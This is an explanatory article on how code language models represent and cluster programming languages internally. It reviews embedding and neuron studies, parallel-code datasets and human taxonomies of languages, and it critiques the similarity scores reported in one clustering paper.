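# How Language Models Internally Group Programming Languages

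## How models represent code and how people classify programming languages

A code language model is a neural network that learns to continue source code, usually alongside ordinary text. Most such models learn many programming languages at once. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a single network with 13 billion parameters trained on 23 languages, including C++, Python, Java and Go. The same weights process every language. Researchers have therefore asked whether code in certain languages produces similar activity inside the network, and whether the resulting groups match ones programmers already recognise, such as the C family or the scripting languages.

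Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares languages inside two of Meta's open-weight Llama models. *Beyond Language Boundaries* (Yun, Gu and colleagues, 2025) clusters nineteen languages by the vectors a model produces for them. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (Yin, Gu and Shen, 2025) looks for parts of a model that serve a single language. Gu and Shen worked on both of the last two studies, which come from Shanghai, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement with Kargaran's group in Munich.

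### One loop inside a model

A loop that counts from 0 to 9 begins `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` in Java and `for i in range(10):` in Python.

A tokenizer first cuts each line into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed list. CodeGeeX's list of 52,224 tokens is adapted from an earlier model for ordinary text, with extra entries for runs of spaces. The Java line becomes about fourteen tokens, roughly `for`, `(`, `int`, `i`, `=`, `0` and so on, and the Python line becomes about seven. The model then looks up a vector for each token (5,120 numbers in CodeGeeX) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Since `for` is the same token in both languages, both lines start with the same vector.

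These vectors pass through a stack of layers (39 in CodeGeeX). The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps.

The first step, attention, mixes information from other tokens into each hidden state. In a decoder-only model, the kind discussed here, that information comes only from earlier tokens. If each line enters the model alone, the hidden state of `for` is identical in Java and Python at every layer because no token precedes it. The two lines first differ at the second token. By the last `i` of the Java line, the hidden state can contain information about the integer declaration, the starting value and the limit.

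The second step, the feed-forward part, works on each token separately and contains the neurons. In the definition that Kargaran and colleagues use, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector by one column of learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for that token, and the neuron counts as active when it is above zero. Further weights turn all the activations in the layer back into a hidden state. CodeGeeX has 20,480 such neurons per layer, or about 800,000 in all. Yin and colleagues also count units in the attention modules, which Kargaran and colleagues leave out, and report about 1.5 million neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

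After the top layer, the model converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After `for i in`, a well-trained model gives `range` a high probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Zheng and colleagues also put a comment naming the language before each segment of CodeGeeX's training code. Neither these labels nor the loss contain information about which languages are related, so any grouping inside the network has to come from regularities in the code itself.

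### From hidden states to a similarity score

Comparing the two loops token by token is awkward when one has twice as many tokens as the other, so researchers usually represent a piece of code as a single vector, called an embedding. They often compute it by averaging the hidden states at some layer.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, and a two-token Java snippet had the hidden states (2, 6) and (4, 2). Their average is (3, 4). Let the embedding of the Python version be (4, 3). Cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

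(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

An unrelated Java snippet at (5, 0) scores 0.6 against the first snippet, at (3, 4), and another at (4, −3) scores 0. The measure runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction, so (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 with (3, 4).

The averaging method also affects how similar two programs appear. Kargaran and colleagues use a position-weighted average, which gives more weight to later tokens. In a decoder-only model, the hidden states of later tokens can draw on more of the program. If the second Java token gets twice the weight of the first, the Java embedding moves to about (3.3, 3.3) and its similarity to (4, 3) rises from 0.96 to 0.99, even though neither program has changed.

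Averaging many embeddings of code in one language gives a language vector. If the Python sample is mostly data analysis and the C sample is mostly device drivers, the difference between their vectors reflects subject matter as well as language, and no later calculation can cleanly separate the two. Using parallel programs, which do the same thing in different languages, holds the subject matter fixed.

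### Where parallel programs come from

According to *Automated Snippet-Alignment Data Augmentation for Code Translation* (2025), few projects exist in parallel versions in different programming languages, even on GitHub, and most collections of parallel code come from sites that publish solutions to programming problems.

One of these is GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial site with solutions in up to seven languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. Zhu, Suresh and Reddy (2022), in *Multilingual Code Snippets Training for Program Translation*, collected 1,625 problems from it. Contributors follow a comment template, so the researchers could split each program at its comments and match the snippets across languages, with manual checks where the template failed. Variable names and logical flow stay the same across languages. Coverage is uneven, with 13,929 matched snippets between C++ and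 Java but only 700 between C and PHP. Kargaran and colleagues kept only programs that exist in all seven languages and divide into the same number of snippets in each, which left 581 snippets per language.

The alternative is to match whole programs that solve the same problem, as in CodeNet, a collection that spans 55 languages. These solutions can differ in names, methods and logic, and Zhu and colleagues report that only about half of them are correct. GeeksforGeeks code also contains errors, and *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that some programs in XLCoST, a larger collection from the same site, do not compile.

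HumanEval-X, which Yin and colleagues use, is smaller and was made by hand. Zheng and colleagues took the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, an OpenAI test set, and rewrote the prompts, solutions and tests in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. This gives 820 solutions, counting the Python originals. They adapted the code to each language's conventions. For example, Python's `bin` function puts "0b" before a binary number but Java's equivalent does not, so they changed the Java tests.

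Variable and function names can distort comparisons between languages in both datasets. When every GeeksforGeeks version of a program uses the same variable names, some of the similarity between embeddings comes from those names rather than from the languages. In HumanEval-X, the Java, Go and JavaScript versions use names like `sumOfDigits`, while the C++ versions use names like `sum_of_digits`, as Python programmers do, so naming alone could make the C++ embeddings more similar to the Python ones.

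The GeeksforGeeks and HumanEval-X sets share only C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. GeeksforGeeks has no Go, HumanEval-X has no C, C# or PHP, and neither has Ruby, Haskell or Visual Basic. Yun and colleagues judged that a balanced parallel set for their nineteen languages probably couldn't be collected from real projects, so they had GPT-4o write one.

### How people sort the languages

There is no agreed taxonomy to hold a model's groups against. Yun and colleagues list four common schemes.

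Paradigm is the style of computation a language supports, such as step-by-step procedures in C, objects that bundle data with operations in Java, or functions without side effects in Haskell. Type systems differ in when they check that a value is of the right kind. Static languages check before the program runs, and dynamic languages check while it runs. Type systems also differ in strictness, since strongly typed languages reject mismatched values and weakly typed ones silently convert them. Execution method separates languages compiled to machine code from those an interpreter runs directly, with bytecode, an intermediate form, in between. Lineage is a language's descent from earlier languages. Surface syntax is how the code looks on the page, and it has its own column because a model receives only tokens.

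| Language | Paradigm | Type checking | Usual execution | Main ancestry | Blocks marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | procedural | static | machine code | B, Algol | braces |
| C++ | procedural, object-oriented | static | machine code | C, Simula | braces |
| C# | object-oriented, some functional | static | bytecode | C++, Java | braces |
| Java | object-oriented, some functional | static | bytecode | C++ | braces |
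| Go | procedural, partly object-oriented | static | machine code | C, Pascal, Oberon | braces |
| JavaScript | object-oriented, functional | dynamic | interpreter, run-time compiler | Scheme, Self, Java | braces |
| PHP | procedural, object-oriented | dynamic | interpreter | Perl, C | braces |
| Python | object-oriented, procedural, some functional | dynamic | interpreter | ABC | indentation |
| Ruby | object-oriented, some functional | dynamic | interpreter | Perl, Smalltalk | the word `end` |
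| Haskell | functional | static | machine code | Miranda, ML | indentation |
| Visual Basic | procedural, object-oriented | static or dynamic | bytecode or machine code | BASIC | words such as `End If` |

Each column groups the languages differently. JavaScript shares braces with Java and dynamic type checking with Python. Haskell shares static type checking with Go and meaningful indentation with Python.

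Grouping languages by type checking and grouping them by whether they use braces give results that agree only slightly more often than chance. Without Visual Basic, which allows both static and dynamic type checking, the remaining ten languages form 45 pairs. The two groupings agree on a pair when both put the languages together or both keep them apart, which happens for 24 of the 45 pairs. Two unrelated groupings with groups of these sizes would agree on about 22. A set of model clusters could therefore match one of these schemes perfectly and the other hardly better than chance, so the claim that a model's groups "match human taxonomy" is meaningless unless it specifies the scheme.

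Researchers disagree even within a single column. Yin and colleagues group Go with Python and JavaScript, as interpreted or run-time-compiled languages with automatic memory management. Go does manage memory automatically, but its standard compiler produces machine code in advance, and the Go project's FAQ lists the efficiency of a statically typed, compiled language as a design goal. The study covers only five languages, so moving Go to another group affects four of the ten language pairs.

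### The trouble with paradigms and family trees

Paradigm is the most familiar of these schemes and has the worst reputation among specialists. Krishnamurthi (2008), in *Teaching Programming Languages in a Post-Linnaean Age*, called paradigms "a moribund and tedious legacy of a bygone age" that language designers ignore, and wanted teachers to stop organizing courses around them. Harper (2017), in *What, if anything, is a programming paradigm?*, objected that the term has no precise definition, so no precise conclusion can follow from it. He borrowed a comparison from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, in which two of the three zebra species are close relatives and the third is not, so stripes are a poor guide to kinship. Harper would instead classify languages by the structure of their types.

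Some languages are hard to classify by paradigm. Bohrer (2024) points out in *Programming Language Case Studies Can Be Deep* that Scala is clearly both functional and object-oriented. Java now lets programmers pass functions around as values, yet few functional programmers would call it a functional language, partly because its community has different traditions. A model given only code has limited access to that kind of distinction. The functional label also covers both Haskell, which is statically typed, and Lisps, most of which are dynamically typed. The Go project's own answer to whether Go is object-oriented is "Yes and no."

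Krishnamurthi's alternative, as Bohrer describes it, is to teach individual features, such as type inference or lazy evaluation, and treat each language as a bundle of them. This suits the study of models rather well, since researchers can ask whether loops look alike in two languages without first classifying the languages.

The lineage of programming languages does not form a tree. *Taxonomy and genealogy of programming languages*, from the online History of Programming Languages (HOPL) database, treats lineage as a pattern of influence in which a language can have more parents than children, and rejects the usual family trees as inaccurate. Hierarchical clustering, which Yun and colleagues apply to their nineteen languages, always produces a tree, whether or not the languages' history forms one.

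### The C family and the scripting languages

The C family usually means C and the languages that adopted its basic syntax: braces around blocks, semicolons after statements, and a `for` loop with three parts in parentheses. C, C++ and C# clearly belong, but usage varies for Java. Yun and colleagues include Java when they discuss shared control structures, but also list a separate Java family under historical lineage. Kargaran and colleagues write of "C-family PLs and Java", which suggests that Java is not a member. In their FAQ, Go's developers describe the language as "mostly in the C family (basic syntax)", but credit Pascal and its successors for the way it handles declarations and packages. JavaScript and PHP also qualify on syntax alone, though most people would classify them first as scripting languages.

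*Scripting* (Ousterhout, 1998), the standard account of scripting languages, is older than most of their present uses. It defines them by their job of gluing together components that others wrote in a system programming language such as C, C++ or Java. It describes them as "typeless" and usually interpreted. Its examples include Perl, Python, Visual Basic and the Unix shells, and it later mentions JavaScript for the web.

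Ousterhout's term "typeless" and Yun and colleagues' description of Python as strongly typed differ mostly in terminology. Ousterhout meant that programmers need not declare in advance what kind of value a variable will hold, which people now call dynamic typing. Python is dynamically typed in this sense, but it is also strongly typed because adding a number to a string raises an error.

Ousterhout's description of how scripting languages are used has held up less well. He wrote that people rarely use them for complex algorithms and data structures, but GeeksforGeeks consists of Python solutions to such problems alongside the same solutions in C. Because parallel programs like these perform the same task in each language, they can't show the difference in use by which he defined the category. If Python, PHP and JavaScript lie close together in such data, the reason is more likely to be missing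 type declarations or shared vocabulary than a common role as glue between components.

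## Early embedding studies: shared tokens and the language component

In 2023, two groups compared programming languages inside small code models. Katzy, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *On the Impact of Language Selection for Training and Evaluating Programming Language Models*, compared the vectors of individual tokens across twenty languages. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, worked with whole programs and tried to separate the part of an embedding that depends on the language from the part that depends on what the program does. (This is Alex Gu of MIT, not the Gu of the two Shanghai studies.)

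Both groups used CodeBERT, a Microsoft encoder model that learns by filling in masked tokens from the code on both sides. A token's hidden state therefore depends on the code before and after it, so even a `for` at the start of a program can have different hidden states in Java and Python.

### The same token in twenty languages

Katzy and colleagues took up to 100,000 files per language from The Stack, a collection of permissively licensed code. Besides popular languages, they chose some with unusual grammar, such as Lisp, COBOL, Assembly and WebAssembly. They found 2,718 tokens that occur outside comments in all twenty languages, and computed vectors for many occurrences of each token in files the models had not trained on.

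Let A be the set of vectors for one token in the first language and B the set for the same token in the second. Each vector x in A gets the score of its best match in B, and the token's similarity is the average of those scores:

sim(x, B) = the largest cos(x, y) over all y in B

sim(A, B) = the average of sim(x, B) over all x in A

The similarity of the two languages is the average over all 2,718 tokens, so a rare token counts as much as a common one.

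Suppose `for` has the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in Java and (1, 0) and (4, 3) in Python. The first Java vector has a perfect match, which scores 1, and the second scores 0.6 with its best match, (4, 3), so the similarity is their average, 0.8. Averaging all four pairs would give only 0.6. The formula deliberately uses the most favourable matches, partly because a token can have several uses. In Julia, for example, `end` closes a block but also stands for the last position in an array. With best matching, Ruby's block-closing `end` can be paired with the same use in Julia, and Julia's other use doesn't lower the score. The result can depend on the starting language. In the `for` example, matching from Python to Java gives 0.9.

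The researchers trained one set of models from scratch, using CodeBERT's architecture and training a separate network on each language alone. For the second set, they started with a version of CodeBERT already trained on Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go, and fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the twenty languages.

In the from-scratch models, C++, Python, Go, Java and JavaScript were closest to one another. Cuda, Nvidia's extension of C++ for graphics processors, was close to C++. R, Mathematica, COBOL and Assembly were far from everything else. Lisp, Emacs Lisp and WebAssembly were also far from the other languages, and were no closer to each other than to the rest, even though all three write code as nested lists in parentheses.

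This grouping fits the human classifications poorly. The close group includes both statically and dynamically typed languages, and both languages that use braces and languages that use indentation. Lisp and Emacs Lisp share ancestry and syntax but don't group together. Only C++ and Cuda look like a family. The pattern is closer to a core of popular languages surrounded by unusual ones. The highest and lowest similarity scores differ by only 0.19.

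COBOL and WebAssembly may be distant from other languages because of a shortage of data. The Stack had only 2,978 COBOL files and 5,359 WebAssembly files, and Katzy and colleagues found that the vectors within each language were inconsistent. Mathematica's vectors, by contrast, were the most consistent of all but still unlike those of other languages. R and Mathematica code is mostly mathematical and statistical, which could explain part of their distance. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the researchers did not find Julia or Fortran, which are also used for scientific computing, to be similarly isolated.

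The fine-tuned models showed the same broad pattern, with a range of 0.23, but Go was close to more languages than it was in the from-scratch models. The earlier training had included Go, so its position partly reflects the training data. This is a reason for caution about the later finding by Yun and colleagues that Go is the most central of nineteen languages.

### Do separately trained models share coordinates?

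The from-scratch comparison may be flawed. Cosine similarity compares two vectors coordinate by coordinate, which makes sense within one network, but the same coordinate may represent different things in two separately trained networks.

If a network represents `for` as (1, 0), swapping the two coordinates everywhere, together with the weights that use them, moves `for` to (0, 1). The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0, even though every prediction stays the same. Networks that start from different random weights therefore need not end up with the same arrangement, but those that start from the same weights may keep roughly the same coordinates, at least if training does not change the weights too much.

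It is unclear whether the from-scratch models shared their starting weights. According to the paper, the researchers reinitialized all the weights for each language, but neither the paper nor the readme for their code gives a random seed. The readme, listed under *PL Similarity* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, says they used a standard training script from the company Hugging Face and reset the parameters. A later copy of such a script on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, imports a function for fixing the random seed, so the models could have started with identical weights.

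If the networks had unrelated coordinates, tokens should be far less similar between languages than within a language, where both vectors come from the same network. Katzy and colleagues found tokens only marginally more similar within languages than between them. This indirect evidence makes it seem more likely than not that the networks shared a starting point.

Even then, a language would appear more distant if training on it moved the weights further, regardless of what its tokens represented. The fine-tuned models are more reliable evidence because they certainly started from the same weights, though they also drifted apart over 100,000 training steps. Their agreement with the models trained from scratch supports the broad division between near and far languages, but small differences in rank mean little in either setting.

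### A language part and a meaning part

Utpala and colleagues avoided this problem by processing all the languages with the same network. They assumed that the embedding e of a program is a sum:

e = s + a

Here s is the language part, which they call the syntax component, and a is the meaning part, which should be the same for a Python program and its C translation. They estimated s in three ways, all of which need only a sample of code in each language, not parallel programs.

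The simplest way, centering, assumes that every program in a language has the same s. Averaging the embeddings of n programs then gives

m = (1/n) Σ (s + aᵢ) = s + (1/n) Σ aᵢ

If the meaning parts cancel out, the average m is approximately s, and subtracting m from each embedding leaves the meaning part. This average is the language vector from the previous section, which is therefore an estimate of the language part.

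For example, let the language part be (2, 0) for Python and (0, 2) for C, and let the meaning part be (1, 3) for a sorting program and (−1, −3) for a searching program. The Python programs then have embeddings of (3, 3) and (1, −3), and the C programs have embeddings of (1, 5) and (−1, −1). The average embedding for each language equals its language part, (2, 0) for Python and (0, 2) for C. Subtracting each language's average from its programs' embeddings moves both sorting programs to (1, 3), which raises their cosine similarity from 0.83 to 1.

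The paper treats the average meaning part as small when n is large, but a larger sample only brings it closer to the typical meaning of code in that language, which need not be small. If the C sample contained only sorting programs, its average would be (1, 5) however many there were, and subtracting it from a C sorting program would leave (0, 0). This has little effect on comparisons between languages when the typical meaning is the same in each. When it differs, the estimated language parts include the difference in subject matter.

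The other two methods allow the language part to vary from program to program. They assume that it lies along a few directions perpendicular to the meaning part, and they remove each embedding's components along those directions.

Low-rank decomposition finds separate directions for each language. It puts the embeddings of n programs in a matrix E, one per row, and looks for the closest matrix of rank r, meaning one whose rows all combine the same r directions:

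minimize ‖E − Eᵣ‖², where Eᵣ has rank at most r

Singular value decomposition gives these directions as the columns of a matrix V. The meaning part is then a = e − VVᵀe. This calculation doesn't compare languages with each other, so the strongest directions in Python code may well contain meaning that Python shares with C.

Common-specific low-rank decomposition uses one set of directions for all languages and finds them from the language vectors. It collects these vectors as the columns of a matrix M and approximates M as

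M ≈ c1ᵀ + SΓᵀ

The vector c is common to all languages, and 1 is a column of ones that repeats c for each language. The columns of S are the directions in which languages differ, all perpendicular to c, and Γ contains each language's position along those directions. The meaning part of an embedding e is a = e − SSᵀe.

In the example, the language vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) have (1, 1) in common and differ along (1, −1). Deleting everything along (1, −1) moves both sorting programs to (3, 3) and both searching programs to (−1, −1), so translations again coincide. But a third program with the meaning part (3, 1) would also end up at (3, 3), making it indistinguishable from the sorting programs. The method removes any differences in meaning that run in the same direction as differences between languages.

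### Language identification and code search

Utpala and colleagues tested the split on five models: CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, StarEncoder and CodeT5+. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, to identify the programming language. The probe's accuracy was high on the original embeddings but dropped by at least 70% in all five models after they removed the language part. For CodeT5+, it was close to random guessing.

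The high initial accuracy shows that the language is easy to read from the embeddings. The drop is less informative, at least for centering, because a linear probe depends largely on differences between the languages' averages, and centering moves every average to about zero. The probe's accuracy would fall even if the language could still be recognized from something else, such as how widely its embeddings are spread. The common-specific method also brings the averages together as it removes more directions, which probably explains why accuracy fell steadily as r increased for that method but not for the per-language one.

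Code search is a better test because it also shows whether the meaning survives. Given a program in one of seven languages, the task was to find a program in another language that does the same thing, using XLCoST, the large GeeksforGeeks collection. A search scores 100 if the correct program comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third and so on. The average scores for CodeT5+ were:

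| Programs in the database | Original embeddings | Centering | Low-rank, per language | Low-rank, common-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target language | 89.51 | 91.35 | 92.18 | 91.14 |
| Several languages, without the query's own | 48.99 | 54.99 | 61.33 | 58.13 |
| Several languages, including the query's own | 29.89 | 34.62 | 36.75 | 41.65 |

When all candidates are in one target language, their language components are nearly the same and barely affect the ranking. When the database also contains programs in the query's own language, unrelated programs in that language can outrank the correct translation. The common-specific method raised the score from 29.89 to 41.65, recovering only about a fifth of the loss relative to searching a single target language. The larger database also contains more candidates, so the language component does not explain the whole loss.

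The scores for individual languages hint that C# and Java are grouped together. With one target language, C#, Java and Python queries all scored between 88 and 92. When the database held several languages but not the query's own, Python queries scored 65.26, Java queries 31.19 and C# queries 24.71. Similar language components could explain the larger drops for C# and Java, because C# queries would then bring up unrelated Java programs, and Java queries unrelated C# programs. The scores alone don't show which languages the wrong answers came from.

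Centering made results worse in three of the five models. For CodeBERT, when the database excluded the query's language, centering lowered the score from 38.21 to 31.72, while the common-specific method raised it to 52.05. Centering probably removed some meaning along with the language component, as the derivation suggests.

None of the methods improved UniXcoder, whose original training already aligns programming languages. After Utpala and colleagues fine-tuned the models to bring translations closer together, removing the language part had no significant benefit. So the size of the language part depends on how a model was trained, not just on the code.

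### Comparing the language parts

The language component of an embedding interferes with code search, but studies that group languages need it. Subtracting each language's own average from its vectors would erase the differences these studies look for, so they usually subtract a single average, taken over all the languages, from every vector.

In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) measured the cosine similarity of randomly paired programs in three pretrained models. The averages were high, from 0.74 to 0.98 depending on the model and layer, because all the embeddings share a large common component. For example, if the language vectors were (10, 1) for Python, (10, 2) for Ruby and (10, −3) for C, every pair would have a similarity above 0.85. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), would leave Python and Ruby pointing in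 the same direction and C in the opposite one.

Program length may also affect how similar the language vectors are. In the competition solutions that Diera and colleagues used, average length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust, and languages that differed more in length tended to have less similar vectors. After the researchers subtracted the overall average and kept only programs of similar length, Python and Ruby were still close in all three models, and C and C++ in two of them. A shared offset and program length therefore don't account for all of the language component.

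*Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (Rahman, Guha and Menon, 2026) tested whether a model uses this information when it writes code. The researchers averaged hidden states over prompts for Python and over prompts for C++, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding the difference to a model's hidden states shifted its output towards the chosen language in all three models they tried, sometimes even when the prompt asked for the other one. Python was easier to induce than C++. The arithmetic is the same as in the embedding studies, but those studies averaged over finished programs rather than prompts.

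Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, tested whether separately estimated changes of function and language can be added together. They estimated the change for the intended function using only other languages, and the change for the intended language using only other functions. They then added both to the internal state produced by a prompt that specified neither. Four recent models usually produced a working program for the intended function in the intended language, although the main tests covered only four tasks. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, showed no such effect.

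Christensen and colleagues also added a third term for strategy, such as recursion or iteration, but it separated less cleanly from language. When they changed the strategy of a Java program using a difference estimated from Haskell, the model wrote valid Java in a noticeably Haskell-like style, so the difference had carried over some of the language as well as the strategy.

### Newer embedding models

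Whether embeddings still cluster by language without such treatment depends on the model. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen embedding models on solutions to 3,712 competition problems in C++, Java and Python. A model succeeded on a program if the ten nearest embeddings included a solution to the same problem in either of the other two languages. Success rates ranged from 12.6% for UniXcoder to 99.6% for CodeR, a recent model designed for code. In the best models, differences between languages now hardly interfere with matching programs by meaning.

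The low scores don't necessarily come from clustering by language, because the database excluded the query's own language. Even if a C++ program matched only Java programs, one of those would still be the correct answer. Something else in the embeddings must be outweighing meaning, and personal style is a good candidate. The models that did badly on this test were very good at finding other programs by the same author, with success rates of 89% to 97%. An embedding therefore needs at least a style part in addition to the language and meaning parts.

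More direct evidence of language clusters is harder to interpret. In *Bridging the Programming Language Gap*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted 9,702 programs from XLCoST, which formed one cluster per language before training and mixed together afterwards. The clusters came from an untrained network that processes syntax trees, so they are not evidence about pretrained language models. Developers still treat separation by language as an unsolved problem. For example, *UniCoR* (2025), a training method for code search, includes a step that aligns the embeddings of different programming languages.

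UniXcoder's last place is odd, since it seemed to need no correction in 2023. The choice of programs may explain this. Translations from GeeksforGeeks keep the same variable names, while competitive programmers write their solutions independently, so matching names may account for part of UniXcoder's earlier success.

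## Clustering nineteen languages by their embeddings

The language part of an embedding interferes with code search, but Yun and colleagues used it to sort programming languages into families. They studied C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Kotlin, Dart, Swift, Go, Rust, PHP, Python, Ruby, Raku (a successor to Perl), Visual Basic, AppleScript (Apple's language for automating Mac applications), Fortran, Pascal, Haskell and Scala. They also included English for comparison.

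### From language features to language vectors

Three programming language experts at the researchers' university drew up a list of basic features from official documentation, and two of the researchers reviewed it. Each feature had to distinguish the languages and be expressible in every language studied. The 21 features are variable definition, branching, `for` loops, `while` loops, input and output, three kinds of operator, library imports, parameter passing, return values, exceptions, four data structures (arrays, lists, sets and maps), three parts of object-oriented programming (class definition, object creation and inheritance), and two operations typical of functional programming (map and filter). The map operation applies a function to every item in a collection, and filter keeps the items that pass a test.

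For each feature, GPT-4o then wrote 100 snippets in each of the nineteen languages, using a prompt that named them all. Its instructions were to vary the snippets as much as possible within a language and to make them do the same things across languages. This produced 2,100 snippets per language, or 39,900 in all, and took $83 and 51 hours of computing. Three experts read a tenth of the snippets to check their syntax, variety, fit to the feature and whether they did the same things across languages. They had GPT-4o correct or replace those that failed.

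The researchers turned the snippets into vectors with text-embedding-ada-002, which OpenAI introduced in *New and improved embedding model* as a single replacement for five earlier embedding models. They averaged the 100 vectors for each feature, then combined each language's 21 feature vectors into one language vector. They write only that they "aggregated" the feature vectors, which most likely means averaging but could also mean joining them end to end.

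Because every language has the same number of snippets on the same topics, differences in subject matter shouldn't distort the language vectors.

### Similarity scores that do not fit the formula

The researchers compared every pair of language vectors with a rescaled cosine, meant to run from 0 to 1:

similarity(a, b) = ½ + ½ cos(a, b)

Five mainstream languages, C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, were close to one another, with an average score of 0.43. Go had the highest mean similarity to the other eighteen languages, with Java just behind, and Haskell had the lowest. English was further from the group than any programming language, and Visual Basic was the closest language to it.

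A cosine can be recovered from any of these scores by doubling it and subtracting 1. The results are strange:

| Published score | Value | Cosine according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Highest among the five mainstream languages | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Lowest among the five mainstream languages | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Go, mean | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Java, mean | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| Fortran, mean | 0.23 | −0.54 |
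| Haskell, mean | 0.17 | −0.66 |
| English, mean | 0.088 | −0.82 |
| English with Haskell and Fortran | 0.03 | −0.94 |

According to the formula, the vector for English would point in almost the opposite direction to those for Haskell and Fortran, and even the most similar mainstream languages would be nearly unrelated.

These figures are not just odd but impossible, because nineteen vectors can't all point away from one another. For n vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs depends only on their sum, s. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, a study of Reddit comments, give the relation as

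average cosine = (‖s‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The squared length ‖s‖² can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(n − 1). For nineteen languages that minimum is about −0.06, which the formula converts to a similarity of 0.47. But the highest mean in the matrix is 0.39, for Go, so the average over all pairs must be below 0.47. The published formula therefore can't produce the published scores from any nineteen vectors, whichever embedding model is used.

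The figures for English give a second contradiction. Its average cosine with the nineteen languages could be −0.82 only if their vectors pointed in similar directions, roughly opposite to English, with an average similarity to one another of at least 0.83.

The scores don't fit what people know about plain cosines from ada-002, though it is arithmetically possible that the researchers never applied the formula. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68* compared a sentence about a recession with one about tulips and got 0.70. In another thread, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002’s embedding*, a user's lowest scores were about 0.6, generally between different kinds of text such as natural language and code. These tests are informal, but a plain cosine of 0.03 between English and Haskell would be far below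 any score these users reported.

An unreported rescaling seems the most likely explanation. Some forum users rescale cosines from the range 0.68–1 to 0–1. If Yun and colleagues did the same, Go's mean of 0.39 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.80 and English's mean to about 0.71, both ordinary values for ada-002. This is a guess, because the paper describes no such step. It links to a public code repository, where the actual calculation should be visible.

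Subtracting the average vector, the usual way to remove a shared offset, can't explain the scores by itself, because subtracting the average of the nineteen languages and then taking plain cosines would have given at least one language a negative mean.

How much can be concluded from the matrix depends on how it was rescaled. Any increasing function preserves the ranking of pairs by similarity. Tacheny (2026) uses this property in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* to put different embedding models on one scale. If the hidden rescaling used such a function, the ranking still holds, and Haskell is still unlike most of the other languages.

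Rescaling the similarity scores can change which language has the highest average, even if it keeps all the pairs in order. Suppose one language has similarities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two others, and a second language has 0.2 and 0.78. The first has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.49. Squaring every score keeps the pairs in order but changes the means to 0.25 and 0.32, which puts the second language ahead. Go's average is only 0.01 higher than Java's, so a nonlinear rescaling could have put Go first.

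The sizes of the scores mean very little. Tacheny found that English sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.76 (out of 1) for one embedding model and 0.19 for another. An average of 0.43 among mainstream languages is similarly hard to interpret, particularly when the scale is unknown.

Go's central position also depends on which languages are in the set. A language's mean similarity is high when its vector points in roughly the same direction as the average of all the others. More than half of the nineteen languages mark blocks with braces, as Go does, so the set favours languages of that type. Yun and colleagues attribute Go's position to properties of the language, such as vocabulary it shares with many others. They did not test this by changing the set, and adding OCaml, F# and Lisp might well move the centre.

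The paper also doesn't explain what the researchers embedded to represent English. The 39,900 snippets include exactly 2,100 for each of the nineteen programming languages, which leaves no English texts. The researchers attribute the high English scores of Visual Basic and AppleScript to syntax that deliberately resembles English. That is plausible, but Fortran, which also uses words such as `then` and `end if`, is tied with Haskell as the language least like English.

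### How Ward clustering works

The last step turns the similarity matrix into a tree. Ward's method starts with every language in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that are cheapest to merge. The cost is the increase in spread, where spread is the sum of squared distances from each language to the centre of its cluster. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the cost of merging clusters A and B as

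cost = (|A| × |B|) / (|A| + |B|) × (distance between their centres)²

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of languages in the clusters.

Suppose that four languages lie along a line, with C at 0, Java at 2, Python at 8 and Ruby at 12. Each step makes the merge that least increases the total squared distance between the languages and their cluster centres. C and Java merge first, which adds ½ × 2² = 2 and puts their centre at 1. Python and Ruby merge next, with their centre at 10, because this adds ½ × 4² = 8, whereas merging Python with the C–Java cluster would add ⅔ × 7² ≈ 33. The final merge joins the two pairs and adds 1 × 9² = 81.

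The tree doesn't show how many clusters to use, so Yun and colleagues used the elbow rule. In the example, the total spread is 91 with one cluster, 10 with two, 2 with three and 0 with four. Adding a second cluster reduces the spread by 81, but adding a third reduces it by only 8. A graph of the totals therefore bends sharply at two clusters, so the rule gives two clusters.

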